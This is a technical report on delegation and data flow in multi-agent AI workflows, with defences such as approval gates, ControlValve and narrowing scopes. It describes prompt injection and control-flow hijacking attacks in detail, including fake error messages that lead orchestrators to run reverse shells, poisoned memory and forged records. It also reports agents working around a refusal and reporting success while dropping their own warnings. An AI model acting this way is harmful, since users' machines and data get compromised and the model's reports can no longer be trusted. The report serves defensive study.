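# Control and data-flow dependencies in multi-agent AI workflows, and what reviewers must check before a run

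## Delegation, data handoffs and the authorised run

A multi-agent AI workflow is software in which several language models divide a task and pass work to one another. Each model runs as an agent, which repeatedly chooses a step, acts through a tool and reads the result until it reaches a stopping point. A tool is any outside function the model can call, such as a web search, an email account, a database or a machine that runs code. In *A practical guide to building agents*, OpenAI sorts tools by use into those that fetch data, those that take actions, and those that are themselves agents, which an agent calls much as it would call a search engine.

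OpenAI recommends getting as much as possible out of one agent before adding more. It suggests splitting the work when one set of instructions has too many if-then branches, or when an agent keeps picking the wrong tool from a set of similar ones. OpenAI's developer page *Orchestration and handoffs* warns that splitting too early adds prompts, logs to read and points where someone has to give approval, without necessarily improving the work.

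An orchestrator, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, divides a workflow's task, decides which agent acts next and collects the results. A subagent receives a task and some authority from the orchestrator and reports back to it. Peer agents exchange work but have no authority over each other. Any of them may use shared state, meaning a memory, file, database or message board that several agents can read or write.

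An imaginary company uses such a workflow to pay its suppliers. An orchestrator directs four subagents. The reader opens supplier emails and extracts the invoices. The matcher has access to the company's ledger and checks each invoice against it. The payer sends the money, and the report writer writes up the results for the finance staff.

### Control dependency and data dependency

Agent B has a control dependency on agent A if B acts, or acts with certain powers, because of A's decision, as when the payer acts on the orchestrator's instruction. B has a data dependency on A if A produced or altered what B reads, either directly or through shared state. For example, the matcher works on invoices that the reader extracted.

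Delegation and data can follow different paths. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a workflow using a control graph, which lists the permitted delegations and handoffs, and a separate message graph, which specifies who receives each output. It also includes a routing rule for choosing the next action and a "state contract" that sets who may modify a shared piece of work, how to merge updates and where a run can resume. In the invoice workflow, the control graph alone would have lines from the orchestrator to each subagent but none between the reader and the matcher. A dependency graph shows both control and data connections, and the analysis tool AgentFlow recovers one from a program's source code.

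It is easy to slide from here into thinking that delegation is pure control and a handoff pure data. Neither holds.

Delegation means giving another agent a task together with the authority to carry it out. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines it broadly, as a series of decisions about allocating tasks that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) deals with delegation in access-control software, where a person delegates authority to an agent, which may pass parts of that authority to another agent. The person can restrict the authority to stated conditions, set a time when it expires, limit the number of further delegations, or require several people to consent.

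Delegation passes text between models as well as authority. The orchestrator sends the subagent a brief, and the subagent sends back a report. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs each subagent in its own conversation and returns only the subagent's final message to the orchestrator. The orchestrator then chooses its next step partly based on that message. The report is therefore a data dependency, and it can influence the orchestrator's actions even though the orchestrator is supposed to be in control.

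The wording of a handoff can matter even when no permissions change. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied safety blockers, conditions that somebody must resolve before the workflow may act. They confirmed that the upstream agent had detected the blocker correctly, held the source permissions fixed, and varied only the text that the next agent received. Every blocker stayed binding when that agent received its state directly, but blockers that arrived in a compressed summary or as part of a plan repeatedly weakened into caveats that the agent could acknowledge and then set aside. The run may still end well after a blocker is weakened, so a good outcome is weak evidence that the handoff was sound.

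Sun and colleagues use "handoff" for the summaries and plans that agents pass on, but in many software kits it means that another agent takes over the conversation. This report therefore uses two terms. A data handoff passes one agent's output to another as input and by itself grants no authority. A conversation handoff transfers control and data together to the agent that takes over.

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of an assistant that may send a report to one partner contact. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice, but a document the assistant retrieves contains an instruction to copy Bob as well. Both texts are relevant to the task. The assistant can rely on the directory because the user had already permitted the choice it settles, but nobody permitted a disclosure to Bob. Restricting the format of an answer doesn't remove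 the problem. If a workflow accepts only "yes" or "no" from a source on whether a draft is approved for release, a one-word answer can still cause confidential data to leave the organisation, so somebody has to establish that the source had the right to give that answer.

An agent can miss the difference because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads together, as text. Prompt injection is text in that material that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) lists data theft and unauthorised tool use among its results. If the assistant does copy Bob, whoever wrote the document has used the assistant's mail account. Security engineers call a component a confused deputy when someone without authority gets it to use its own authority for them.

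For any one link, it is more useful to ask who decides the next step, whose authority the step uses, and whose content the deciding agent reads than to ask only whether the link is control or data. In Bob's case, the assistant decides the next step, the step uses the user's authority, and the content comes from a stranger.

### An agent as a tool, or a handoff of the conversation

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a code library for building agents, offers two ways to bring in a specialist, and the answers to the three questions depend on which one is used.

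In the first pattern, a manager agent calls the specialist as a tool. According to OpenAI's documentation, the manager by default sends the specialist a single string of text and receives the specialist's output. In OpenAI's example, a manager sends a sentence to a Spanish agent and a French agent and assembles their translations. A developer can replace the string with structured input, or add code that checks and trims the specialist's output before the manager reads it.

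A conversation handoff also looks like a tool to the model. According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, an agent that can pass a customer to a refund agent has a tool named `transfer_to_refund_agent`. When the model calls it, the kit switches to the refund agent, which by default receives the entire conversation history. The first agent can attach a small note, such as "duplicate charge, high priority", but the note doesn't replace the history or affect which agent takes over.

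| | Agent called as a tool | Conversation handoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides the next step | The specialist during the call, then the manager | The specialist |
| What the specialist reads by default | One string from the manager | The whole conversation so far |
| Where the result goes | Back to the manager | To the user |
| How control returns | Automatically, when the call ends | Only if the developer adds a handoff back |
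| Whose tools do the specialist's work | The specialist's | The specialist's |

In the customer-service example in OpenAI's practical guide, the triage agent has no tool for refunds, but it can hand off to an order agent that has one. A customer whose message persuades the triage agent to hand off therefore reaches an agent that can issue refunds, and that agent receives the customer's own words in the history. A developer can filter that history. One ready-made filter, `removeAllTools`, removes tool calls from the history, as the Python edition of OpenAI's *Handoffs* explains. Despite its name, it doesn't remove the next agent's own tools.

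Calling the specialist as a tool is safer up to a point, because the manager keeps control and the specialist reads less. But the manager still reads the specialist's output, and may act on it with powers the specialist didn't have.

Automatic checks don't cover every agent in either pattern. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes "guardrails", which test what goes into an agent, what comes out, or what passes through a tool. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final output. An input check written for the refund agent therefore does not run when it comes second. For manager-style workflows, OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that causes the effect.

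Like OpenAI, Docker supports conversation handoffs in its agent software. A developer lists the specialists a router agent may hand off to, and the router automatically gets a tool for switching the conversation to one of them.

### Fixed pipelines, central orchestrators and peers

The links between agents can be set before a run or form during it. In a fixed pipeline, a programmer sets the order of the agents in advance, and a reviewer can list all the control dependencies from the code. The data the agents read still changes from run to run, so a fixed order does not protect against a hostile email that enters at the first step.

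A central orchestrator chooses the next agent during the run. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), which describes a system for mathematical research, presents this as a way to avoid the rigidity of hard-coded pipelines. In addition to the conversation, its orchestrator relies on an execution graph of how tasks depend on one another and a ledger of each task's status, and people can audit both. Before the run, however, a reviewer can know at most which moves the orchestrator may make. Zhou and Zhang contrast agent workflows with older distributed software, where programmers fixed in code which component calls which. Agent workflows assemble their control flow at run time from text that mixes instructions with outside material, so a data dependency can create a control dependency during the run.

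When agents work as peers, the order of work emerges from the messages they send. In Anthropic's "agent teams", members message each other directly and coordinate through a shared task list. Anthropic offers these teams as an alternative to subagents, which return a result to their caller. But subagents can also message each other if Claude named them when it started them. A reviewer who assumes that all traffic passes through the main agent would miss those messages.

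Shared state adds links that are harder to spot, because an agent may write to a common store without any information about who will read the entry or when. Wibowo and Polyzos recommend treating every memory store as a trust boundary, controlling access to it and checking whatever an agent retrieves. They are concerned that a malicious record planted in long-term memory can remain there until a later session retrieves it.

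Real systems mix these shapes. *Selective Verification* treats who holds authority and how the next step is chosen as separate design decisions. A supervisor, a hierarchy or a group of peers can each follow fixed transitions or choose from the current state of the run. Some frameworks require developers to declare every branch and loop beforehand, while OpenAI's kit lets them write ordinary code without defining the whole graph. In *Learning to Hand Off* (2026), structure can also come from programs that learn from records of earlier runs which workflow to use. Reviewers therefore learn more from checking whether anyone has declared the permitted transitions and stopping conditions, and whether the run can bring in unlisted agents, than from hearing that a system is "orchestrated".

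### Approving a design, a run or an action

A reviewer may have to approve a workflow's design, a run or an action, and approving one doesn't approve the others. Approving the design means accepting which agents the workflow has, which tools and data each can reach, and which links may form between them. Approving a run means permitting one execution of that design for a stated purpose and within stated limits, such as this week's invoices up to a certain total. An execution approved this way is an authorised run. Approving an action means permitting a single step with specific details, such as one payment of one amount to one account.

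Zhou and Zhang's terms fit the lower two levels fairly well. A "grant" delegates part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions. An "approval" is an explicit confirmation by a user or designated reviewer that permits a sensitive operation or enlarges the grant. They distinguish both from the mere availability of a tool. The payer may be able to call the bank's payment function without being allowed to do so today.

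OpenAI's kit lets a developer mark a tool as needing approval. When the model calls that tool, the run records an interruption instead of executing the call, and returns a list of pending calls and a saved state to the application. A person or a policy approves or rejects each call, and the same run then resumes where it stopped. An approval gate is a point where execution waits like this. Gates also work after a conversation handoff or inside an agent that another agent has called as a tool. The developer can gate the call to a subagent as well, but approving that call approves only the delegation, so the subagent's sensitive actions need their own gates.

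"Run" has a narrower sense in that kit. OpenAI's *Running agents* equates one run with one turn of the application, which normally ends when an agent gives a final answer and has no more tool work. An authorised run may contain several of these narrower runs. It can last a long time, since an application can store a paused run and resume it when the decision arrives. Zhou and Zhang point out that by then a contact may have changed, or somebody may have withdrawn the approval that a waiting message depended on.

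Approving each action separately does not give control over the whole run. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent with permission to buy one item delegates to two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one. Each stays within its limit, but the user ends up with two items. A retry after a time-out can also result in a second purchase if the original went through. The limit applies to the whole task, so the system has to count all purchases against it in one place. Zhou and Zhang propose that an agent reserve its share of the limit before buying, with the limit checked and the share reserved in one indivisible step.

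Approval of a run can also fail by losing detail when it is turned into permissions for specific actions. Suppose the user permits the assistant to send one particular summary to Alice, and the written policy records this correctly. The system then issues the assistant a credential for sending mail. The mail service accepts this credential and would deliver any text to Bob.

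## False status reports that redirect an orchestrator: the Cornell Tech experiments

An orchestrator picks its next step partly from what its subagents report, and those reports can contain text that an outsider wrote. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025), Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech got popular agent frameworks to run an attacker's program when the user had only asked to see a file or a web page.

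The Cornell Tech researchers call the attack control-flow hijacking. They define a run as an ordered list of actions, each of which follows from the output of the one before. The run proceeds normally until an agent opens the hostile document. The attack succeeds if every action after that, until the run ends, is one the attacker chose.

### Data and metadata

Triedman and colleagues divide what agents send each other into data and metadata. Data is the content an agent produces, such as a page summary. Metadata is information about the work, such as status reports, error messages and progress updates. In the invoice workflow, the amount on an invoice is data, and a message that the attachment wouldn't open is metadata.

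An orchestrator can't do its job without metadata such as error reports. If a subagent can't open an attachment, a good orchestrator tries another tool or gives the job to another agent. But the orchestrator usually sees only the subagent's account of the error. If a document contains text that imitates an error message, the subagent may relay it as though its own tool had failed, which lets the document's author write part of the status report.

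In the simplest attack in the paper, a user asks to see a file, and the orchestrator sends the file-reading agent, which opens it successfully. The text inside imitates an access error and offers a remedy that involves running code. The file-reading agent reports both to the orchestrator, which, trying to finish the task, tells the code-running agent to apply the remedy. The attacker's instructions thus reach the code-running agent through an agent that cannot run code itself, without any direct contact between the attacker and the code-running agent.

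The orchestrator has become a confused deputy, using its authority over the code-running agent on behalf of whoever wrote the file. Triedman and colleagues describe the subagent as laundering the request, because the request reaches the orchestrator looking like a trusted agent's output.

Whether this is a new kind of attack depends partly on the definition of prompt injection. Triedman and colleagues treat it as separate from prompt injection, which they describe as an attack on a single agent's reasoning. Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* classes it as a variant of prompt injection, which seems right on a broad definition. The distinction still matters for testing, because an agent that resists every injected command when tested alone can still pass on a false error to an orchestrator that acts on it.

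### The 2025 experiments

The team tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, and changed their default settings as little as possible. They used three of AutoGen's orchestrators. Magentic-One chooses the next agent and keeps a ledger of the task, Selector chooses the next agent without keeping a ledger, and Round-Robin calls the agents in a fixed order. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The team ran CrewAI only with the OpenAI models because the Gemini models didn't work in it.

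Each variant combined a framework, an orchestrator, a model, a type of input, a style of false error and a wording of the user's request, and the team ran each variant ten times. There were three styles of error and two wordings, so most percentages for a given model and orchestrator are based on about 60 runs. In most runs the attacker's program was a reverse shell, which gives the attacker remote command-line access to the user's machine. The team changed the code-running agent to write a marker and stop where it would have started the program, so a success means that the system was about to run the program.

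In the main web attack, an agent visited a page that led it to download another file, and the attack succeeded if the system then ran the attacker's code.

| Framework and orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
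| CrewAI, default | 62% | 43% | – | – |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

Triedman and colleagues report average success rates of 45 to 64% for this attack, but their AutoGen averages for web pages and local files appear to be swapped. The model-by-model figures above average 67 to 77% for the three AutoGen orchestrators, which are the averages the paper lists for local files. If so, the reported range is too low.

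Results also varied widely around the averages. In the local-file attack, Magentic-One executed the attacker's program in 97% of runs with GPT-4o and in 3% with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Against MetaGPT, the local-file attack succeeded in only 3% of runs on average, but the web attack succeeded in about half. When a single page held both the false error and the program, success on AutoGen fell to around 20%. A picture of the page, with no extractable text, still worked in 27 to 36% of runs.

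For comparison, the team tried three known templates for ordinary prompt injection, which succeeded in 0 or 1% of runs wherever they were tested. Hijacking beat those three templates, but it might not beat the best injection somebody could write for these systems.

When the user directly asked for a reverse shell, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran one. Under the web attack, it ran one in 58 to 90% of trials, depending on the framework. The Gemini models are weaker evidence for the paper's argument because they never refused the direct request and carried it out about 40% of the time, so the attack had little safety training to bypass.

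Many people run agents inside a container, which isolates programs from the rest of the computer but doesn't protect the data that agents need inside it. On CrewAI, the team tried an attack that collected a user's personal details and sent them out. With GPT-4o in every role, it worked in 37% of runs when the attack came from a local file and 27% when it came from the web, compared with 68% and 62% for the reverse shell. The data theft took more steps, which probably explains its lower rates.

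### Refusals that the system worked around

In some runs, an agent recognised the danger but the system ran harmful code anyway. A CrewAI orchestrator reasoned that running the file might be unsafe and decided to find a safe way to read it. It created and read a dummy file for practice, noticed that this wasn't what the user had asked for, then went back to the hostile file and ran it. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote its own reverse shell, with a comment warning people not to execute it, and the code-running agent executed it.

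Several CrewAI runs failed in a less dramatic but probably more instructive way. The coding agent identified the program as malicious and wrote warnings into the code, but reported success to the orchestrator. The warnings never reached the orchestrator, which told the coding agent to run the code.

Triedman and colleagues don't count how often this happened, so these are anecdotes, but they fit the distinction between data and metadata. To an orchestrator, a refusal is another status report, and an orchestrator that is good at getting round obstacles may treat it as an obstacle. The warnings in the CrewAI code were part of the data, while the status report contradicted them. This resembles the weakening that Sun and colleagues measured, in which summarizing turned a safety blocker into a caveat. If the matcher in the invoice workflow refuses an invoice, the orchestrator may just look for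 another route, so a reviewer should find out which piece of software stops the payment.

In one AutoGen run, the system ran an attack file even though the user's request and its target were both harmless. The user had asked for a description of a file that shared a folder with several attack files. The system finished the task, then explored the folder, found one of the attack files and ran it.

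### Tests on newer models

The 2025 rates come from tests on 2024 models and are weak evidence of how often the same attack would work today. Tests on newer models use different attacks and measure different harms, so their results can't simply replace the old rates.

Ordinary injection has become much harder against the strongest models, at least on a fixed set of attacks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) split the tools of an existing benchmark among specialist subagents under an orchestrator and ran 949 attack cases per model. Without added defences, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. They warn that the zero may reflect the benchmark's particular attacks, since adaptive attackers in a large public competition succeeded against every frontier model tested. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless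 tasks, so some of its resistance may just be a general tendency to refuse tasks in that environment.

A weak model can look safe because it isn't competent enough to carry out an attack with several steps. Only 2.1% of the attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but it completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks.

The newer attack most similar to control-flow hijacking uses web pages to make agents delegate in a circle. Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, built a CrewAI system of specialist agents that could delegate to one another. Their pages presented a made-up verification procedure that required a second agent, and then required that agent to hand the work back. CrewAI treats each delegation as a tool call that must finish before the caller continues, so the circular request left a call unfinished and crashed the run. The attack succeeded in 80% of runs on average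 across Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted it, and detected it 92% of the time. Safety instructions in the agents' prompts cut the attack's success rate on one model from 100% to 8% but helped the others only modestly.

Crashing a run does much less harm than taking control of a machine, and the crash depends on how CrewAI handles delegation. But the procedure described on the pages still determined which agent acted next. This attack requires delegation, so it can't work against an agent operating alone.

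Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested current products for an even milder failure, wrong answers. They placed forged records in a store of files and asked questions about invented facts. A careful reader could spot each forgery because it predated the record it claimed to correct and lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. In Anthropic's Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 adopted the false answer on 1 of 180 questions when it searched one such store itself, and on 75 when it had to delegate the search to the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. In OpenAI's Codex, with a different forgery, GPT-5.6 Sol adopted no false answers when it read the files itself and 44 when a weaker model read them.

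Delegation to an equally strong model caused almost no errors in those conditions, so the errors came mostly from using a weaker model to read the files. In Claude Code, the weaker model's report mentioned the forgery's missing reference line in only 96 of 180 cases. Even in those 96 cases, Opus 5 accepted the false answer 21 times, compared with only once when it read the files itself. Even without a subagent, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 172 of 180 questions when given a forged correction notice.

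Some of the effect came from how the report arrived. With identical wording, models adopted a forged report in 102 of 120 cases when it arrived as a subagent's result and in 18 of 39 when it arrived as a message from a peer. Explicit commands hidden in the files failed everywhere the team tried them. This roughly matches the 2025 pattern, though the resulting harm was smaller. Models that don't follow injected commands can still accept a false report, particularly from a subagent they delegated to.

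Wang and Mannby found that simple precautions reduced errors. On a set of 40 questions, adding a verifier that required the subagent to quote the original record reduced the errors from 15 to 3. A verifier told only that the store might be unreliable reduced them to 1. The samples are small, and the difference between 3 and 1 is not statistically significant. The attack also did not work in a code repository, where an agent can check a claim with one quick search.

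### Why a fixed order of agents is not enough

The web attack succeeded even when a false report could not change which agent ran next. AutoGen's Round-Robin orchestrator sets the order of agents when the system starts and gives every agent a turn. The attack succeeded in about 77% of Round-Robin runs, averaged over the four models, which was more than with either of AutoGen's other orchestrators.

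Triedman and colleagues don't isolate the reason, but their description of the system suggests one. In every arrangement they tested, each agent could see part of what the others had done. The code-running agent in a fixed rotation always gets a turn, so it reads the false error and its remedy without the attacker needing to persuade an orchestrator to call it.

So a fixed sequence determines which agent acts when, but not what each agent does. Suppose the company hard-codes its invoice workflow to run the reader, then the matcher, then the payer. If the payer can read the run's history, it will still see a supplier's email with a false notice of a failed payment. The company would also have to restrict what the payer can read and the conditions under which it may pay. It could also leave out agents that a task doesn't need, such as one that runs code in a workflow that summarises documents.

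### Other routes between agents

An attack can also reach a powerful agent without the orchestrator choosing that agent. Trail of Bits showed several ways to do this with pajaMAS, a set of small working systems built with Google's Agent Development Kit. In the basic demonstration, a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page induces the web-surfing agent to delegate directly to the code-running agent. The orchestrator makes no mistake, because the system allows the web-surfing agent to delegate.

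A second demonstration uses memory and takes two page visits. The first page gets the web-surfing agent to save a false user preference about how to treat code. When the user later asks for a different page that contains code, the agent follows the saved preference and passes the code on for execution. A reviewer who inspected only the inputs to the later request would see the page's code but not where the preference came from.

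Cycles between agents make this worse. In another of the systems, the code-running agent can publish web pages that the web-surfing agent can read, and the web-surfing agent can call the code-running agent again, so one hijack can produce the input for the next. Trail of Bits recommends avoiding such cycles, or at least controlling them deliberately, since designers sometimes create them without noticing.

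Isolating the code-running agent wouldn't prevent every attack. In one demonstration, the web-surfing agent reads medical records and later copies them into code, and the code-running agent sends the records out when it executes that code. The attack combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, which the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Trail of Bits suggests that a system shouldn't be able to send data out while it has access to untrusted content.

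Trail of Bits also built a system with a defence that fails. Its web-surfing agent can ask a model to check material from the web, but hostile text that arrives by another route bypasses the check. From this and the other cases, the firm argues that checks should be carried out by ordinary code in the orchestration layer, the software that passes work between agents. An agent's own report is a poor basis for a check because an attacker can manipulate the agent into misreporting whether something is safe. The firm proposes that each input carry a record of its source, and that the software add to the record as the input moves and block forbidden transitions without consulting a model. For memory, it suggests storing only values from a fixed list, such as "Fahrenheit" or "Celsius" for a weather assistant.

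The demonstrations show that these routes exist in systems people can easily build. They include no success rates, so they don't show how often an attacker would succeed.

### ControlValve: permitted calls and a rule for each link

A check in the orchestration layer needs a standard to apply. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems* that even advanced models are unreliable at checking whether a message fits the user's goal, partly because the checker sees too little of the run. Their alternative, ControlValve, checks each call against limits drawn up for the task.

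The idea comes from conventional software security, where "control-flow integrity" means that a program can follow only the paths a policy permits, whatever input it receives. Jha and colleagues combine it with least privilege, the principle that a component should have only the powers its job requires.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes ControlValve as working in two stages. In the planning stage, before the system has read any outside material for the task, a language model uses only trusted information to write a graph of the permitted sequences of agent calls. For each link in the graph, it also writes a plain-language rule stating the conditions under which one agent may call the next.

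The agents then start work, and each call has to pass two checks. Ordinary code compares the call with the graph and rejects it if the graph doesn't contain that link. If the link exists, a second model judges whether the content and context of the call obey the rule for that link.

For the user who asked to see a file, a sensible graph would let the orchestrator call the file reader and then answer the user. If the file's text imitates an error and the orchestrator tries to call the code-running agent, the graph check rejects the call. No model takes part in that decision, so it doesn't matter how convincing the false error is.

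Now suppose the user wants a spreadsheet analyzed, which requires code. The graph must include a link to the code-running agent, so the first check will let hijacked calls through along with legitimate ones. Stopping the hijacked calls then depends on the rule and the judge. The rule might allow the agent to run only code that the coding agent wrote to calculate the figures the user asked for. The judge is a language model, and it may have to read the attacker's text to decide whether a call follows the rule. ControlValve is therefore strongest when a task doesn't need the dangerous agent. Its rules also make it more than a fixed order, since Round-Robin set the sequence of calls but put no conditions on them.

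These restrictions also prevent some useful work. Jha and colleagues argue that safety and usefulness fundamentally conflict in multi-agent systems, and the false-error attack shows why. An orchestrator that works around a real error is doing what its users want, but a graph drawn up beforehand will block any workaround the planner didn't anticipate.

The closest available measure of how such constraints affect task success is for a different defence, CaMeL, which commits each agent to a program before it sees untrusted data. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most of the failures came from fixing the plan too early, because some tasks needed an extra step that only became apparent once a result came back. These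 figures don't carry over to ControlValve, which constrains agents differently and can include alternative paths in its graph. But they suggest testing ControlValve, before adopting it, on tasks in which something ordinary goes wrong halfway through.

A different objection, from Villa and colleagues, is that the planning model may write rules that are too loose, leaving a gap for the whole task. In the invoice workflow, a false status report could satisfy the reasonable-sounding rule that the payer may pay "invoices that have been checked". A tighter rule would permit payment only for invoice numbers the matcher had returned, at the amount and to the account in the company's ledger. A person can see the difference by reading both rules before the run, and an ordinary program could enforce most of the tighter one without a judge.

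ControlValve also depends on the planner's information being trustworthy. If the planning model read a store of user preferences like the one in the pajaMAS demonstration, an attacker who had planted an entry there beforehand could influence the graph and the rules.

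## Limiting the authority an orchestrator passes down: the Agentic Principal Chain

A graph of permitted calls, like ControlValve's, determines which agents may start work. Once an agent is running, its credentials determine what it can do, and many workflows give a subagent the same credentials as its caller. The subagent's limits then exist only in its prompt. In the invoice workflow, the payer might have the finance manager's full access to the bank, with an instruction to pay only invoices the matcher has checked. If a hostile invoice causes the payer to ignore that instruction, the bank will still accept its payments.

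### Inherited credentials in common frameworks

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, built a small system in which the first agent receives one broad credential and passes it unchanged to its subagents and tools. The agents' own reasoning determines which actions they take. The researchers tried four attacks, assuming that the attacker controlled everything a model wrote. One turned an agent into a confused deputy, another stole a credential and used it from elsewhere, a third got an agent to use permissions its task didn't need, and the last took over a subagent with more authority than its subtask required. All four succeeded, which is unsurprising because the credential was valid for everything and nothing outside the model checked its use.

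They derive eight requirements from these attacks. Every agent's authority should trace back to a person's grant and only narrow as it passes down. Credentials should work only for the agent that received them, expire quickly, and use keys that change automatically. An operator should be able to revoke them promptly, and a tamper-evident log should tie each privileged action to its chain of delegation. Software outside the model should control which actions are allowed, as Trail of Bits also recommends.

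Dantuluri and Sundi then checked the default settings of four widely used frameworks against the eight requirements. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none. The fourth was the authorisation specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, and it met some. It ties each credential to one server, so a thief can't use it at another, and it provides for short-lived credentials, but it doesn't narrow authority when one agent delegates to another.

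The researchers ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and only read the MCP specification. Their two summaries of MCP differ on revocation, key changes and logging, though both list narrowing as absent. The finding covers only what these frameworks provide by default, since developers can add their own controls to any of them. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents, but they cite an independent audit by Mellafe Zuvic that reached the same conclusion about LangGraph.

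### What OAuth token exchange records

OAuth is the usual standard for letting software act on somebody's account without their password. The software receives a token, a credential that defines what the software may do. An extension called token exchange lets a service swap one token for another when work passes to a new party, and the new token can list the whole chain of parties. The payer's token could show that the payer acts for the orchestrator, which acts for the finance manager. A field in the token can also restrict who may act for whom.

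Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, points out that recording a chain is different from narrowing the permissions passed along it. Token exchange doesn't define how permissions should shrink at each step. An organisation can arrange for narrower tokens, so Dantuluri and Sundi give the standard partial credit on this requirement. But a token for the payer can carry a perfect record of the chain and still include full access to the bank. It also can't express that the holder may use either of two permissions but not both, or take account of what the holder has already done.

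### Scope and how it narrows

Muruaga's proposal, the Agentic Principal Chain (APC), adds these missing parts. A principal is a person or agent that can hold permissions. The chain starts with the person who requests the task and continues through the orchestrator to each subagent. A gateway outside the models holds a signed record of the session, and every tool call must pass through the gateway.

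Each principal has a scope S = (R, A, D, X). R is the set of resources it may use, A the types of action it may take, and D the classes of data it may handle. X is a set of prohibited combinations, written as pairs of action types that may not both occur in one session. When one principal delegates to another, the gateway combines the delegator's scope with a scope defined for the recipient's role:

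S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The recipient keeps only the resources, action types and data classes that appear in both scopes, but it inherits every prohibition from either. Because the gateway calculates the resulting scope, an agent can't use persuasion to get a wider one.

A session also has a budget with six ceilings, which limit how many times the task may be delegated, the total damage score of the resources used, the number of irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, the combining of different domains, and the computing cost. The person's session sets these ceilings at the start, and they can only stay the same or decrease from one principal to the next.

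The damage ceiling requires someone to score every resource from 0 to 1. Muruaga's default formula gives 40% of the weight to how many people and systems a resource affects, 40% to how hard the effects are to reverse, and 20% to how sensitive the data is. In his examples, a shared team document scores 0.40, a customer record 0.72, and sending an external email 0.78.

Suppose the finance manager asks for a report on the week's payments and wants suppliers told that their money is on its way. The manager delegates to the orchestrator, which delegates to the report writer. The scopes and ceilings below are invented. The report has Muruaga's score for a team document, and outgoing mail has Muruaga's score for an external email.

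| | Finance manager | Orchestrator | Report writer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resources (R) | Report, customer records, outgoing mail, payroll file | Report, customer records, outgoing mail | Report, outgoing mail |
| Action types (A) | Read confidential, write, send external, delete | Read confidential, write, send external | Read confidential, send external |
| Data classes (D) | Internal, confidential, payroll | Internal, confidential | Internal, confidential |
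| Prohibited pairs (X) | None | Read confidential with send external | Read confidential with send external |
| Damage ceiling | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Spent before it starts | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

Even if the report writer's role lists the payroll file, the report writer doesn't get access to it, because the orchestrator has no access to pass on. The prohibited pair still applies after the second hop, even if the report writer's role doesn't mention it. The orchestrator spent 0.40 on drafting the report before delegating, so the report writer starts with 1.2 left of its 1.6.

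### Why the reachable damage cannot grow

Muruaga proves that a delegate can never reach a resource that its delegator couldn't reach. A resource is reachable if it is in the principal's scope and its score fits within the remaining budget, which is the ceiling minus what the chain has already used. The gateway intersects the delegate's scope with the delegator's, so the delegate's scope contains only resources that are also in the delegator's. The delegate's ceiling can't be higher than the delegator's. If the amount used also can't be lower, the remaining budget can't be larger, so every resource that passes both tests for the delegate also passes them for the delegator. The same argument applies at each further hop.

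The limit works only if a subagent inherits the amount the orchestrator has already used. Suppose the orchestrator has used 1.2 of its ceiling of 1.8. It has 0.6 left, so it can no longer send external mail, which scores 0.78. If a new subagent started with a ceiling of 1.6 and nothing used, the orchestrator could send mail through it. With the 1.2 carried over, the subagent has 0.4 left and can't send mail either.

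The proof covers a single chain, but an orchestrator usually has several subagents. If two of them inherit the same running total and then keep separate counts, they can jointly overspend, like the two purchasing agents. One shared counter for the session would prevent this and also cover an orchestrator that keeps spending after it delegates.

The proof also doesn't guarantee that damage shrinks at every hop. Muruaga suggests multiplying the ceiling by 0.7 each time, but the proof allows the scope and ceiling to stay the same throughout the chain. The scores are fixed when the system is set up, so an email about lunch uses as much of the budget as an email containing the customer list.

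### Two permitted actions, one forbidden pair

In the example, the report writer is allowed to read the confidential report and to email a supplier. Neither action is harmful alone, but an agent that does both can leak what it read. A system that checks each request separately will approve both.

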